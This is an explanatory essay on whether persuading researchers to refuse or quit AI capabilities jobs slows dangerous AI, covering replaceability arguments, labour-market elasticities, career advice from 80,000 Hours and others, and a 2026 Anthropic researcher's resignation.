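# Does discouraging people from AI capabilities work slow dangerous AI development?

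## What does it mean to discourage capabilities work, and how could that slow AI?

Discouraging people from AI capabilities work means asking researchers, engineers, founders and investors not to help make AI systems more powerful. People who make this request fear that advanced AI could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity, and they think nobody yet knows how to prevent that. They reason that if fewer people do the work, it will go more slowly and leave more time to make AI safe. Critics answer that AI companies will hire someone else, or that such requests keep out the cautious people those companies most need.

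Suppose a gifted graduate who fears advanced AI is offered a job training larger models at a company that already builds some of the world's most powerful ones, and a friend urges her to refuse. Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, writes in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025) that several promising software engineers have asked him about such jobs, and that his answer is always no. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, has made a harder request of people who already hold these jobs. In his October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he acknowledges that there are real reasons to stay but asks them to leave anyway. The dispute is about whether choices like the graduate's refusal would delay dangerous AI, and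 whether they would make anyone safer.

### Capabilities work and safety work

Capabilities work is research, engineering or funding whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. Safety work is meant to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent catastrophic harm. Its technical core is called alignment research. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models of its day.

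Frontier labs do far more capabilities work than safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a 2026 model of how labs might divide their computing power, assumes a baseline of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers. These figures are not measurements, but they fit the judgment of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the charity says the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed AI up, including jobs in marketing and fundraising. It guesses that training larger models on more data speeds AI up the most. Adapting finished models and building applications contribute less directly, although good products attract investment that pays for the next model.

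The graduate's offer is a clear case, but many others are not. When Nate Soares of MIRI published *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), a job-seeker replied to ask whether the request covered building web pages at OpenAI, working on infrastructure at a smaller and perhaps more careful company, or working at a hedge fund that invests in AI. Another reader suggested building products on existing AI and avoiding even web and infrastructure jobs at any company that pushes the frontier forward.

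The line between capabilities work and safety work is even harder to draw. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people mark which of a model's answers they prefer and developers train the model to give more answers like those. Most people in the field count RLHF as an alignment technique because it gives developers some control over how a model behaves. But it also made chatbots far more useful to customers. Rogero calls it a breakthrough for "marketable chatbots", and 80,000 Hours accepts that it has arguably sped up the whole field. The usual definitions classify safety work by its aims and capabilities work by its effects, so RLHF is safety work and may also have been capabilities work.

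Soares asks people to stop pushing the frontier if they do so "directly and purposefully for its own sake", but exempts alignment researchers who regret advancing it as a side effect. One reader objected that nobody who came across the request would admit that it applied to them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) instead proposes that researchers measure the gains in general ability that come as a by-product of safety research, which it calls "capabilities externalities", and report them next to their safety results. For instance, making a model more truthful can amount to making it more accurate in general, whereas teaching it to state its confidence correctly is a more specific safety gain. Measurement would also help against the practice *Safetywashing* (2024) describes, in which researchers and companies present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. But a test of general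 ability would miss much of what RLHF may have done, which was to make models easier to sell.

Some people doubt that building AI conflicts with aligning it. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, suggested in an essay released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) that the labs probably think the two could be complementary, like building aeroplanes and preventing them from crashing. He contrasted this with the view of many safety researchers, who think a better comparison is an environmentalist taking a job in coal.

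### Three ways of slowing AI

Asking a graduate to turn down a capabilities job is a modest way to try to slow AI. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), posted under the pseudonym 307th on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, distinguishes three ways to slow AI by whom they affect.

Under government enforcement, a state restricts or bans some kinds of development. The rule binds everyone in its reach, including developers who think the danger is imaginary. Under voluntary coordination, labs agree among themselves to halt or slow capabilities work, which restrains only those labs that worry enough to sign. Individual withdrawal is one person's decision not to enter, or to leave, capabilities work because of its dangers. (307th stretches the term to cover safety researchers who keep results unpublished for fear of speeding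 up AI, but the choice of job or investment is the central case.)

The same person can favour all of these at once. Jacob Coxon withdrew as an individual in September 2026, resigning from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI on how to train models. In the thread announcing the resignation, Coxon also said that recent incidents had made pacing agreements between American labs more viable, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models.

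The question covers individuals who withdraw from capabilities work and the collective refusals that can grow out of their withdrawal. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, lists ways to slow AI. One is to help researchers who think their work could kill everyone to organise and stop doing it together. They would not need a law or their employer's consent. A joint refusal also differs from a series of individual decisions, because the people who refuse together remove themselves from the pool of potential replacements. Laws and agreements between labs have their own literature, and they matter here mainly where withdrawal makes them more or less likely.

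### From a request to a lower risk

For the friend's advice to make anyone safer, five things have to happen:

1. The request persuades someone who would otherwise have done capabilities work.
2. Employers do not fully replace that person.
3. Labs do less research as a result.
4. Progress in AI slows.
5. The delay lowers the risk.

Each step is a claim about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the person had chosen otherwise. A student who was always going to be a doctor does not slow AI by promising to stay out of it, and neither does a researcher who refuses a job that an equally good candidate then takes. The effect depends on the lasting share, the fraction of a withdrawal that remains after employers have raised pay and hired others. 80,000 Hours doubts that this share is zero, partly because a lab's first choice tends to do the job better than its second.

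A lab that loses a researcher may not lose much research, either. A manager can move someone over from a less important project, so that only the less important work goes undone. How much progress slows depends on its elasticity with respect to researchers, the percentage change in progress from a one percent change in their number. That elasticity may be low if a lab has more good ideas than computing power to test them.

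The case for the last step is that safety research takes time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a version of the argument in which AI systems do part of that research. Slower development would then give researchers longer to use each model for safety work. If development runs twice as fast, they have half as long before better models replace each generation.

A rough formula for the delay puts the earlier steps together:

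delay ≈ w × s × e × T

Here w is the fraction of researchers who withdraw, s is the lasting share, e is the elasticity, and T is the time until dangerous AI would otherwise arrive. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 1 percent of researchers withdraw, 30 percent of that loss lasts, the elasticity is 0.5, and dangerous AI is five years away, the delay is 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 5 years, or a little under three days. The benefit is that delay multiplied by the amount of risk that each day of delay removes.

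Because the terms are multiplied together, the benefit is zero if any term is zero. If employers replace everyone who withdraws, it makes no difference how many people the request persuades. But small terms still leave some benefit, which people on both sides tend to forget. Grace complains that people arguing about AI habitually treat any force that exists as overwhelming, so they count a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. Whether a three-day delay is worth having depends on how much risk it removes and on what the people who withdrew could have done instead.

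The final term could also be negative, meaning that delay raises the risk and a more effective request does more harm. This could happen, for instance, if unused computing power accumulates during the delay and makes later progress sudden, a situation known as an overhang.

The formula also leaves out three ways the effort could backfire. One is that warnings about AI attract new entrants. Someone who hears that AI will be the most powerful technology in history may decide to build it before a less scrupulous person does. Rogero, who wants people to stay away from the labs, notes that safety-conscious people founded most of them. Alexander points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, though this doesn't show that their fear led them to start the companies.

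Labs may also lose their most cautious staff. Only people who worry about AI will heed a request based on that worry, so those who remain will worry less on average. In a reply to 307th, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that if fewer worried people join the leading companies, those companies will still exist and will presumably make somewhat less progress, but a smaller fraction of their staff will care about the danger. Safety teams can lose people too. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton describes leaving for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the systems of Anthropic and other AI companies.

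Work could also move from careful developers to careless ones. Grace summarises a version of this objection in which criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones develop advanced AI first. The same could happen between countries if a campaign slowed only American labs. Overall progress might then slow a little while the risk went up, because a less careful developer would be in the lead.

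### Warning and discouraging

Discouraging people from building AI is different from warning them that it is dangerous, though the debate often treats the two as a single activity. A warning is a claim about the world, and a listener who accepts it can act on it in many ways. Discouragement asks the listener specifically not to build AI. Warnings could attract a rush of new entrants, while discouragement could remove cautious staff and shift work to careless developers. Grace lists persuading researchers and funders to stop as a separate strategy from getting the message to the world that AI is becoming seriously dangerous.

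Many people warn about the dangers of AI without leaving their jobs at AI labs. Beatrice Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that when Coxon resigned, two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed much of what he had said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Nolan also mentions a July 2026 letter, signed by more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, that called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development but did not commit signers to leaving.

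One can also discourage people without warning them about the danger. Someone who thinks the danger is nonsense may still turn down a lab for a better salary elsewhere, or because friends would disapprove. Grace includes payments and public reproof among the ways to stop people who do not agree. Alexander set out the case for treating AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies, and his mildest suggestion was to glare a little at a friend who goes into capabilities research.

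Coxon's description of Anthropic shows that the effects can differ. Staff there understand the stakes well, he wrote, but they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. If he is right, the warning persuaded them completely and became their reason for carrying on. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander counts public awareness among the things that would help bring about a global pause, but he attacks a package he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which includes the demand that worried employees quit.

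This distinction affects what the evidence can show. If a warning led somebody to found a frontier lab, that counts against the warning, or at least against how people gave it. It is much weaker evidence that asking the graduate to turn down her job would backfire, because she already believed the warning before her friend spoke to her.

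## Who has asked researchers to stay away, and has anyone listened?

Like the friend who urges the graduate to turn down her job, several well-known writers on AI risk have published requests of this kind since 2022. 80,000 Hours has also had to decide what to tell people who already have job offers. They disagree about which jobs to refuse, and it is much harder to find out how many people have refused one because of them.

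### The requests

When Grace published her essay in December 2022, people who worried about AI already tended to agree that they shouldn't speed it up, but few of the people she knew were trying to slow it down. She wanted readers to stay out of capabilities work and also try to persuade researchers, funders and hardware manufacturers to stop. She was tentative about particular schemes, and said only that the first guess about whether to try to slow some AI research should be a strong "probably".

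People often told Grace that persuasion was hopeless. She answered that the median machine learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, and that people who accept the argument that AI is dangerous often haven't changed what they do. She thought it wouldn't be hard to help them organise and act on it.

A tougher objection is that refusing is pointless if a rival will build the dangerous system anyway. Grace modelled this as a game between two players, here two AI developers, who each own ten units of value. Building costs one unit. If only one developer builds and the world survives, the builder takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both lose everything. One developer's expected payoffs are then:

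| | The other refrains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

Each developer should do what it expects the other to do. If it expects the other to build, for example, it should build too, because losing 6 is better than losing 10. With Grace's payoffs, matching the other developer is best whenever the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 percent. Below 45 percent a developer should build whatever the other does, and above 90 percent it should refrain.

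The payoffs are invented, and extinction counts as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction were ten times worse, the lower threshold would fall from 45 percent to about 8 percent. Someone who put the risk at 10 percent would then do best to build only if they expected others to build. In that range, a public refusal could help even if the employer replaced the person at once, because it would give other developers some reason to expect restraint. But one employee's refusal is weak evidence of what a company will do.

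Soares was blunter a few months later in *Request*, where he called pushing the frontier of AI "highly anti-social" and predicted that everyone would die if people built artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can) before they understood it. He thinks humanity must build it eventually, so he did not ask anyone to stop forever. He suggested that researchers instead work out why modern AI systems perform so well, ideally with colleagues who promise not to use their insights to advance capabilities in the meantime.

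The replies are a small sample of how people react to such a request. The job-seeker who asked whether it covered web pages and hedge funds was trying to follow it, but safety jobs were hard to get, especially outside the United States, and an AI company was one of the obvious fallbacks. Another commenter thought safety organisations should hire people in bulk to keep them out of capabilities work. A third expected this to backfire because some people would go into capabilities to be paid to leave. Others rejected the request. One asked what good it could do "given that China exists", and another thought holding AI back was the antisocial choice because AI could relieve so much misery.

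In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rated working directly on capabilities, or directly funding it, as "maximally bad". Like 80,000 Hours, he considered building applications less harmful than improving the underlying language models, though he worried more about the most promising applications. He advised against investing in any AI company that might be short of funds. He considered shares in Google or Microsoft acceptable because those companies have so much cash that their share price hardly affects what they spend on AI. He wasn't troubled by ordinary use of AI, and he thought probing models for weaknesses was generally good.

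Mowshowitz also warned that people who go into AI to help end up, by default, working mainly on capabilities, though he gave no figures. This could happen during hiring, when, 80,000 Hours has heard, companies suggest that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours publishes career guides and gives free one-to-one advice, so the graduate might well ask it about her offer. Its overall verdict on working at a frontier lab is "it's complicated", but its advice on particular jobs is fairly definite.

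It recommends technical safety research and engineering, some governance research and advocacy, designing the policies by which a company decides whether a system is safe to release, and information security, which includes stopping thieves from copying a model. It says people can reduce risk in these jobs even if their employer is making the world more dangerous overall. It advises against research and engineering that makes models more powerful, and against jobs in business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, human resources, sales and operations. It makes an exception for readers who trust the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome" about its being a force for good.

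The graduate should therefore normally refuse the offer to train larger models. But the exception is wide, because a graduate who already admires the company will feel that she meets the condition. 80,000 Hours itself warns that a lab's staff are a biased source on this point, since people who believe in a lab's decisions are more likely to work there.

The advice used to be more permissive. In the June 2023 version, 80,000 Hours already considered advancing capabilities "probably harmful" overall, but it added that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It guessed that recommending such jobs was sometimes right. Its warnings covered a shorter list of roles, mainly in marketing, commercialisation, fundraising and making the training of very large models more efficient. It listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to safety among the main attractions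 of working at one, and judged that the three leading labs seemed reasonably inclined towards caution.

80,000 Hours substantially revised the guide in August 2024. It replaced the reassurance about junior jobs with a rule of thumb against work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards AI that transforms the world. The charity calls this rule "pretty reasonable" but not always decisive. It now treats the chance to influence a lab's culture as a bonus that "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. The revised guide also gives reasons to be wary of OpenAI in particular. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, and he regained control after employees threatened to leave. Several senior safety staff resigned in spring 2024, citing a lack of support. OpenAI had also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, but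 ended the practice after a public outcry. By the time of the revision, there were also more places to work outside the labs, including government institutes and independent evaluators.

The charity did not reach its position by consensus. For a separate article, it asked 22 people it considered especially well informed, and knew to hold a range of views, whether someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should be open to jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven replied, anonymously, and they disagreed. Because the charity chose the group partly for its variety and half of them didn't answer, a tally of the replies would be weak evidence of what experts in general think.

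One of the eleven advisers argued that a single person's contribution is too small to matter. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add about one six-thousandth to the total. The adviser thought the experience that person gained could do much more for safety later, though the argument would not excuse major labs or funders. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical acts, but it declined to say the argument is never right.

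The estimated delay depends on how many people are counted as part of the field, and most people who publish at NeurIPS are not training frontier models. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* (2024), Mowshowitz estimated that hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, directly advance the frontier in dangerous ways. With the same invented values as before, the rough formula for delay gives about an hour if one person leaves a field of 6,000, and between six and seven hours if one person leaves a field of 1,000. Both delays are short, but delaying the whole world by hours may be a large effect for one person's career.

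Mowshowitz used the interview to attack the charity's guidance. He thought it reasonable to take a safety job at a lab after checking that it was real safety work and would not end up as capabilities work. He could also accept someone joining Anthropic if they were willing to quit as soon as the company asked for something harmful. But he called it "indefensible and insane" for people who share his fears to build frontier models to gain experience or influence. He expected the job to change them before they could use either. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, replied that the charity's advisers roughly agreed on most career questions but were "all across the map" on this one. Some people whose judgement Wiblin respected thought it insane *not* to take almost any job at a lab.

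Critics have also accused 80,000 Hours of steering people to the labs through its job board. The charity listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, including IT support, product management and general software engineering, and described them as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems. It did not warn applicants about the companies' record. After a private complaint, it took down one engineering job and left most of the others up. The charity was therefore discouraging some capabilities work while advertising jobs that helped the labs grow, and it could have either increased or reduced their recruitment overall.

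### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 is the clearest recent case of someone leaving capabilities work because of its dangers. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge amount of data and gains much of its general ability. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether.

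Resigning cost Coxon a lot of money, which suggests he was serious. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave, and Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that his stock options were two months from vesting. According to Nolan, Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion.

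The Associated Press reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, MPR News, 2026). Five days after the resignation, the technology blogger paddo wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that they had received 169 million views, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike had received for his resignation from OpenAI.

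Coxon asked less of his colleagues than the news coverage might suggest. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced his thread. Coxon urged lab researchers to consider what the next few years would feel like, and whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He asked whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to "call for different conditions". He did not ask anyone to quit, which is why Bengio's letter a month later was the harder request.

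Several of Coxon's colleagues spoke up. Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, said in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. According to Nolan, Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. According to paddo's summary, he then published a plan to keep building.

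These replies count against Grace's hope that it would be easy to get people already convinced to act. Senior people at Anthropic accepted nearly everything Coxon said about the danger and stayed. In terms of Grace's game, they expected the other developers to build, so they thought it better to build too. But Hubinger and Marks are weak examples of people ignoring a request to leave capabilities work, because both work on safety. Soares exempted alignment researchers, and Mowshowitz and 80,000 Hours both consider safety jobs at labs acceptable. Coxon's fellow pretraining researchers were a better test, but their silence on social media would not show whether any of them had begun looking for other work.

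It isn't clear that discouragement moved Coxon, either. He had spent three years in pretraining research, so he must have started around the time Soares and Mowshowitz were asking people not to, and if he read them, they didn't stop him. The reasons he gives in his thread concern what he saw at the two companies, including that many OpenAI staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He may have picked up some of the arguments against capabilities work from others, but the public record doesn't show that he withdrew because anyone asked him to.

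### Other people who left

In February 2026 at least four prominent people left AI labs within about a week, but none of them is a clear case of someone giving up capabilities work because it is dangerous. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* presented the departures as part of a pattern of people responsible for AI safety leaving over ethical concerns, a description that fits less well when each departure is considered individually.

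Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic with a letter warning that the world was in peril. He left the field, planning to study poetry, but he had been a senior safety researcher, so his departure reduced safety work. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in the *New York Times* over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared what the company might do with what users had confided to the chatbot, a serious concern but a separate one from extinction. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted friendly farewells, and Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Of the four, they come closest to being capabilities researchers, and they gave no sign of leaving because of the danger.

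Where people go next matters as much as why they leave. In 2021 seven OpenAI employees left, partly over differences about safety, and started Anthropic. All seven would count as safety-related resignations, but they created another frontier lab. Coxon's first departure was from OpenAI to Anthropic, where he did more pretraining research. Joe Benton left the labs when he moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR, but he had not been doing capabilities work, and he continued doing work meant to reduce risk.

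A count of withdrawals should therefore exclude safety staff, people who left for other reasons, and people who moved to a competitor. Of the departures described here, only Coxon's remains. A list of famous resignations mostly counts other kinds of departure. There must be other withdrawals, since researchers can resign quietly and many people who refuse a job never say so publicly.

### What numbers could show

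80,000 Hours describes the labs as rapidly growing organisations that hire fast and pay well. This growth doesn't show that nobody listened, because the labs might have grown faster without the discouragement. Suppose a lab had 1,000 employees in 2022 and 4,000 in 2026, but would have had 4,200 if nobody had ever discouraged anyone. Discouragement would then have kept out 200 people, nearly 5 percent of the workforce the lab would otherwise have had, even though the lab quadrupled in size. A lab's growth depends mostly on investment and demand, which would hide any effect of this size.

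A few resignations don't prove that the appeals worked. Coxon may have been about to leave for some other reason, or Anthropic may have filled his post within a week. The number of signatures on the July 2026 staff letter suggests that far more worried people stay than leave.

Data on where people end up working is more useful than headcounts, but it is easy to misread. Programmes such as MATS, which pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors, can ask where their graduates now work. If many had gone to frontier labs, that wouldn't show that they had ignored the advice to stay out of capabilities work, because the labs employ a large share of alignment researchers. We would need to know what work each person does, and that can be hard to classify, as with RLHF. A high share in safety jobs wouldn't prove that the programme or anyone's request had diverted them from capabilities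 either, because people who apply to learn alignment research have usually already decided that they want to do it.

A survey of people who turned down capabilities jobs would address the question more directly, but no one seems to have published one. Nobody has a list of such people to sample from, and those who volunteered would tend to be the ones who were proudest of refusing. Someone who disliked the salary or the city might later remember having had a moral objection. The survey would also need to ask whether respondents had a real offer, because turning down a job they could not have got would not slow development.

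A randomised trial could give better evidence. An organisation that gives career advice could recruit several hundred people who were seriously considering capabilities jobs at frontier labs, and randomly assign each to one of two conversations. Both groups would get the usual advice, but one would also hear the full case against taking the job from somebody who believes it. Researchers would check what work each person was doing two and five years later, without knowing which conversation that person had had. They would separately count those who had gone to another lab, started a company, moved into safety or left AI, because someone who is talked out of a capabilities job at Anthropic and then takes one at xAI has not stayed away from capabilities work.

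The trial would have to be fairly large. If 40 percent of the comparison group took a capabilities job and the extra argument reduced that to 30 percent, the researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. To detect a fall from 40 to 35 percent, they would need nearly 1,500 in each group, which may be more suitable candidates than any one adviser sees in a year. Even a good trial might miss a smaller effect.

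Researchers would also learn little from the trial about a public event like Coxon's resignation, which everybody heard about at once. Labs have better evidence. They could take the candidates with an unanswered offer on September 8 and compare the share who accepted with the share in earlier months. They could do the same for resignations among pretraining staff. Anthropic's expected listing would complicate the comparison, because it gave candidates a strong reason to accept just as Coxon was giving them a reason to refuse. Comparing Anthropic with labs that were not so close to listing would help a little, but Coxon also criticised OpenAI, and his posts reached people considering every lab.

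## When one researcher stays out, does someone else do the work?

The graduate can tell her friend that if she turns the job down, the lab will offer it to the next person on its list and train the larger model anyway. This is the replaceability argument. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours explained it with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken her post and saved many of the same patients, so her choice probably saved fewer than 100 lives. By the same reasoning, people who take harmful jobs add less harm than they seem to, because others would probably have done much of it in their place.

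In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes oversimplified the argument by suggesting that a person's direct effect is typically near zero, and it used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. By 2015 it thought the argument showed only that the true effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, and it apologised for not having corrected itself sooner. If the true effect is half of what it seems, a job that appears to do great harm still does serious harm.

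Even if replacement were complete, many people would think the graduate should refuse. 80,000 Hours noted that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it anyway. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog objected that the philosopher William MacAskill's version of the replacement argument has "no moral limit to what it can justify". People's attitude to the excuse that someone else would do the work may also affect how many withdraw. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports experiments on whether people justify selfish choices this way. The results fit the idea that a clear social norm limits the use of the excuse. Public disapproval of capabilities work might therefore make the graduate less willing to use it, whether or not it is true.

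### Full replacement and no replacement

If AI labs were like British medical schools, someone else would do all the work of a researcher who stayed out. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) explains that the number of medical training places is nearly fixed and there are more qualified applicants than places. If one applicant goes elsewhere, another takes the place, and the country trains as many doctors as before.

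Her answer would be entirely false if labs hired everyone who was good enough. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn calls this "threshold hiring" and gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that he says expands as fast as it can find people able to do the work. Everyone else who met the standard already has an offer, so when a good candidate turns such a firm down, nobody replaces them and the lasting share is one.

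Frontier labs resemble both because they get far more applications than they can accept but also spend months pursuing particular people. The lasting share for most of their jobs is probably between zero and one, and it depends on how workers and employers respond to pay.

### How supply and demand set the lasting share

Call the elasticity of labour supply *s*: if pay rises by 1 percent, the number of people willing to do the work rises by *s* percent. Call the elasticity of demand *d*: if pay rises by 1 percent, labs want *d* percent fewer people. (In the rough formula for delay, *s* stood for the lasting share itself. Here it is the elasticity of supply.)

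Now suppose that *x* percent of the people willing to work at labs withdraw. Labs are short of staff, so they raise pay by some percentage *p*. The higher pay attracts *sp* percent more people, which leaves the number of willing workers down by *x* − *sp* percent. It also makes labs want *dp* percent fewer. Pay stops rising when these two are equal:

x − sp = dp, so p = x / (s + d)

Employment has then fallen by *dp* percent, or *x* × *d* / (*s* + *d*). Dividing by the original withdrawal of *x* percent gives

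lasting share = d / (s + d)

For example, suppose that labs employ 1,000 researchers, *s* is 1 and *d* is 0.5. If 30 of them withdraw, pay rises by 2 percent. The higher pay brings in about 20 new people and labs leave the other 10 posts unfilled, so the workforce shrinks by about a third of the number who withdrew.

This arithmetic applies even to a single graduate who turns down a lab. If 1,000 refusals would move the market, each has on average a thousandth of the effect. Most refusals have no effect on pay, but occasionally one is enough to make a lab raise its offers or drop a post. 80,000 Hours adds that the lasting share is slightly larger in a market with few employers, as in frontier AI, than in one with many.

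Some more invented values show how much the elasticities matter:

| Situation | s | d | Pay rise if 1% withdraw | Lasting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 33% |
| Few people can do the job | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.7% | 83% |
| Labs will pay almost any price | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9% | 9% |
| Few people can do the job, and labs will pay almost any price | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5% | 50% |

When few people can do the job, higher pay attracts few replacements, so most of the loss remains. But if labs will pay almost any price, they keep raising their offers until they have filled nearly every post. Frontier AI may combine these two conditions, as in the last row, where pay rises most but the lasting share is in the middle. Very high pay is therefore a poor guide to the lasting share, because it could come from scarce workers, determined employers or both.

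Economists struggle to measure these elasticities even in ordinary professions. One study that 80,000 Hours cites estimated the elasticity of nurse supply to a single hospital at 1.3 to 3.8, and a later one estimated it at 0.1. If *d* were 0.5, these estimates would imply a lasting share of anywhere from 12 to 83 percent. There is no comparable study of frontier labs, so the evidence on them is indirect.

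### How many people could take the job?

Fortune (2026) estimated that fewer than 1,000 research scientists can build the most advanced language models. A headhunter quoted in Wallstreetcn's *From Interns Paid 5,000 Yuan a Day* (2026, in Chinese) said that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining. Matt Ward, head of recruiting at the coding-tool company Cursor, starts some searches by assuming that only 50 people in the world can do the job well, according to IT Home's *In Silicon Valley's AI Talent War, Money Is No Longer Enough* (2026). Recruiters profit from scarcity and may exaggerate it. But if these estimates are even roughly right, *s* is close to zero for the top jobs, at least for a few years.

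More money also has less effect on people who are already rich. Cursor held daily meetings about how to win over particular candidates, and bought an unusual stringed instrument for one who had trained as a classical violinist. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* mentions that top researchers also care about computing power, influence over what their employer builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach.

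The supply of less senior people responds more to pay. According to Wallstreetcn, an ordinary AI researcher in China would accept a little over 1 million yuan a year in 2025 but expected over 2 million in 2026. Doctoral students interning in core teams at the largest companies can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, about half of what an average doctoral intern earned in a month two years earlier. One student's manager had told him he could expect 3 million yuan a year after graduating, and the student said he wanted to graduate that same year.

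American labs also recruit from abroad. PYMNTS's *AI Startups* reports visa filings in which OpenAI offered 29 technical staff base salaries of $200,000 to $530,000, and Anthropic offered 14 people $300,000 to $690,000. These filings cover only one type of visa, so they don't measure all hiring from abroad, but they show that the pool of candidates is larger than the American workforce.

The labs have hired quickly. In 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to The Information. By 2025 OpenAI had about 4,000. This growth doesn't measure *s*, because many of the new employees worked in sales or operations and the labs were also becoming more famous and better funded. But the labs couldn't have grown this much if hardly anyone could do the work.

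The graduate's lasting share is therefore probably lower than a senior researcher's, and it is likely to fall over time as higher pay leads more students to choose machine learning and more engineers to retrain. Labs have time to replace nearly everyone who withdraws if dangerous AI is 20 years away, but if it is three years away, a student who switches to machine learning today might arrive too late to matter.

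### How much will labs pay?

DeepMind's staff cost around $345,000 each in 2014, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The highest pay in the field had reached $500,000 by 2017, and top software engineers could get more than $700,000 around 2023. Meta began its hiring campaign in 2025. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, also from DeepLearning.AI, cites reports of packages worth up to $300 million over four years, which a Meta spokesperson called false. It also cites reports of a $200 million package for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large models.

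Muppidi's *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* reports that OpenAI signalled it would raise pay when Meta hired away some of its researchers. The formula assumes this response. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts them at 46.2 percent of revenue, compared with an average of about 6 percent at 18 large technology companies before they went public.

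Staff cost the labs nearly half of their revenue, and stock awards dilute investors' holdings, but the labs can afford to spend much more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing ahead of its stock market listing, reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. Paying 1,000 researchers $10 million each would cost $10 billion a year, less than 8 percent of that cash. An employer that has committed so much to computing power has a strong reason to hire enough staff to use it, which suggests that *d* is low.

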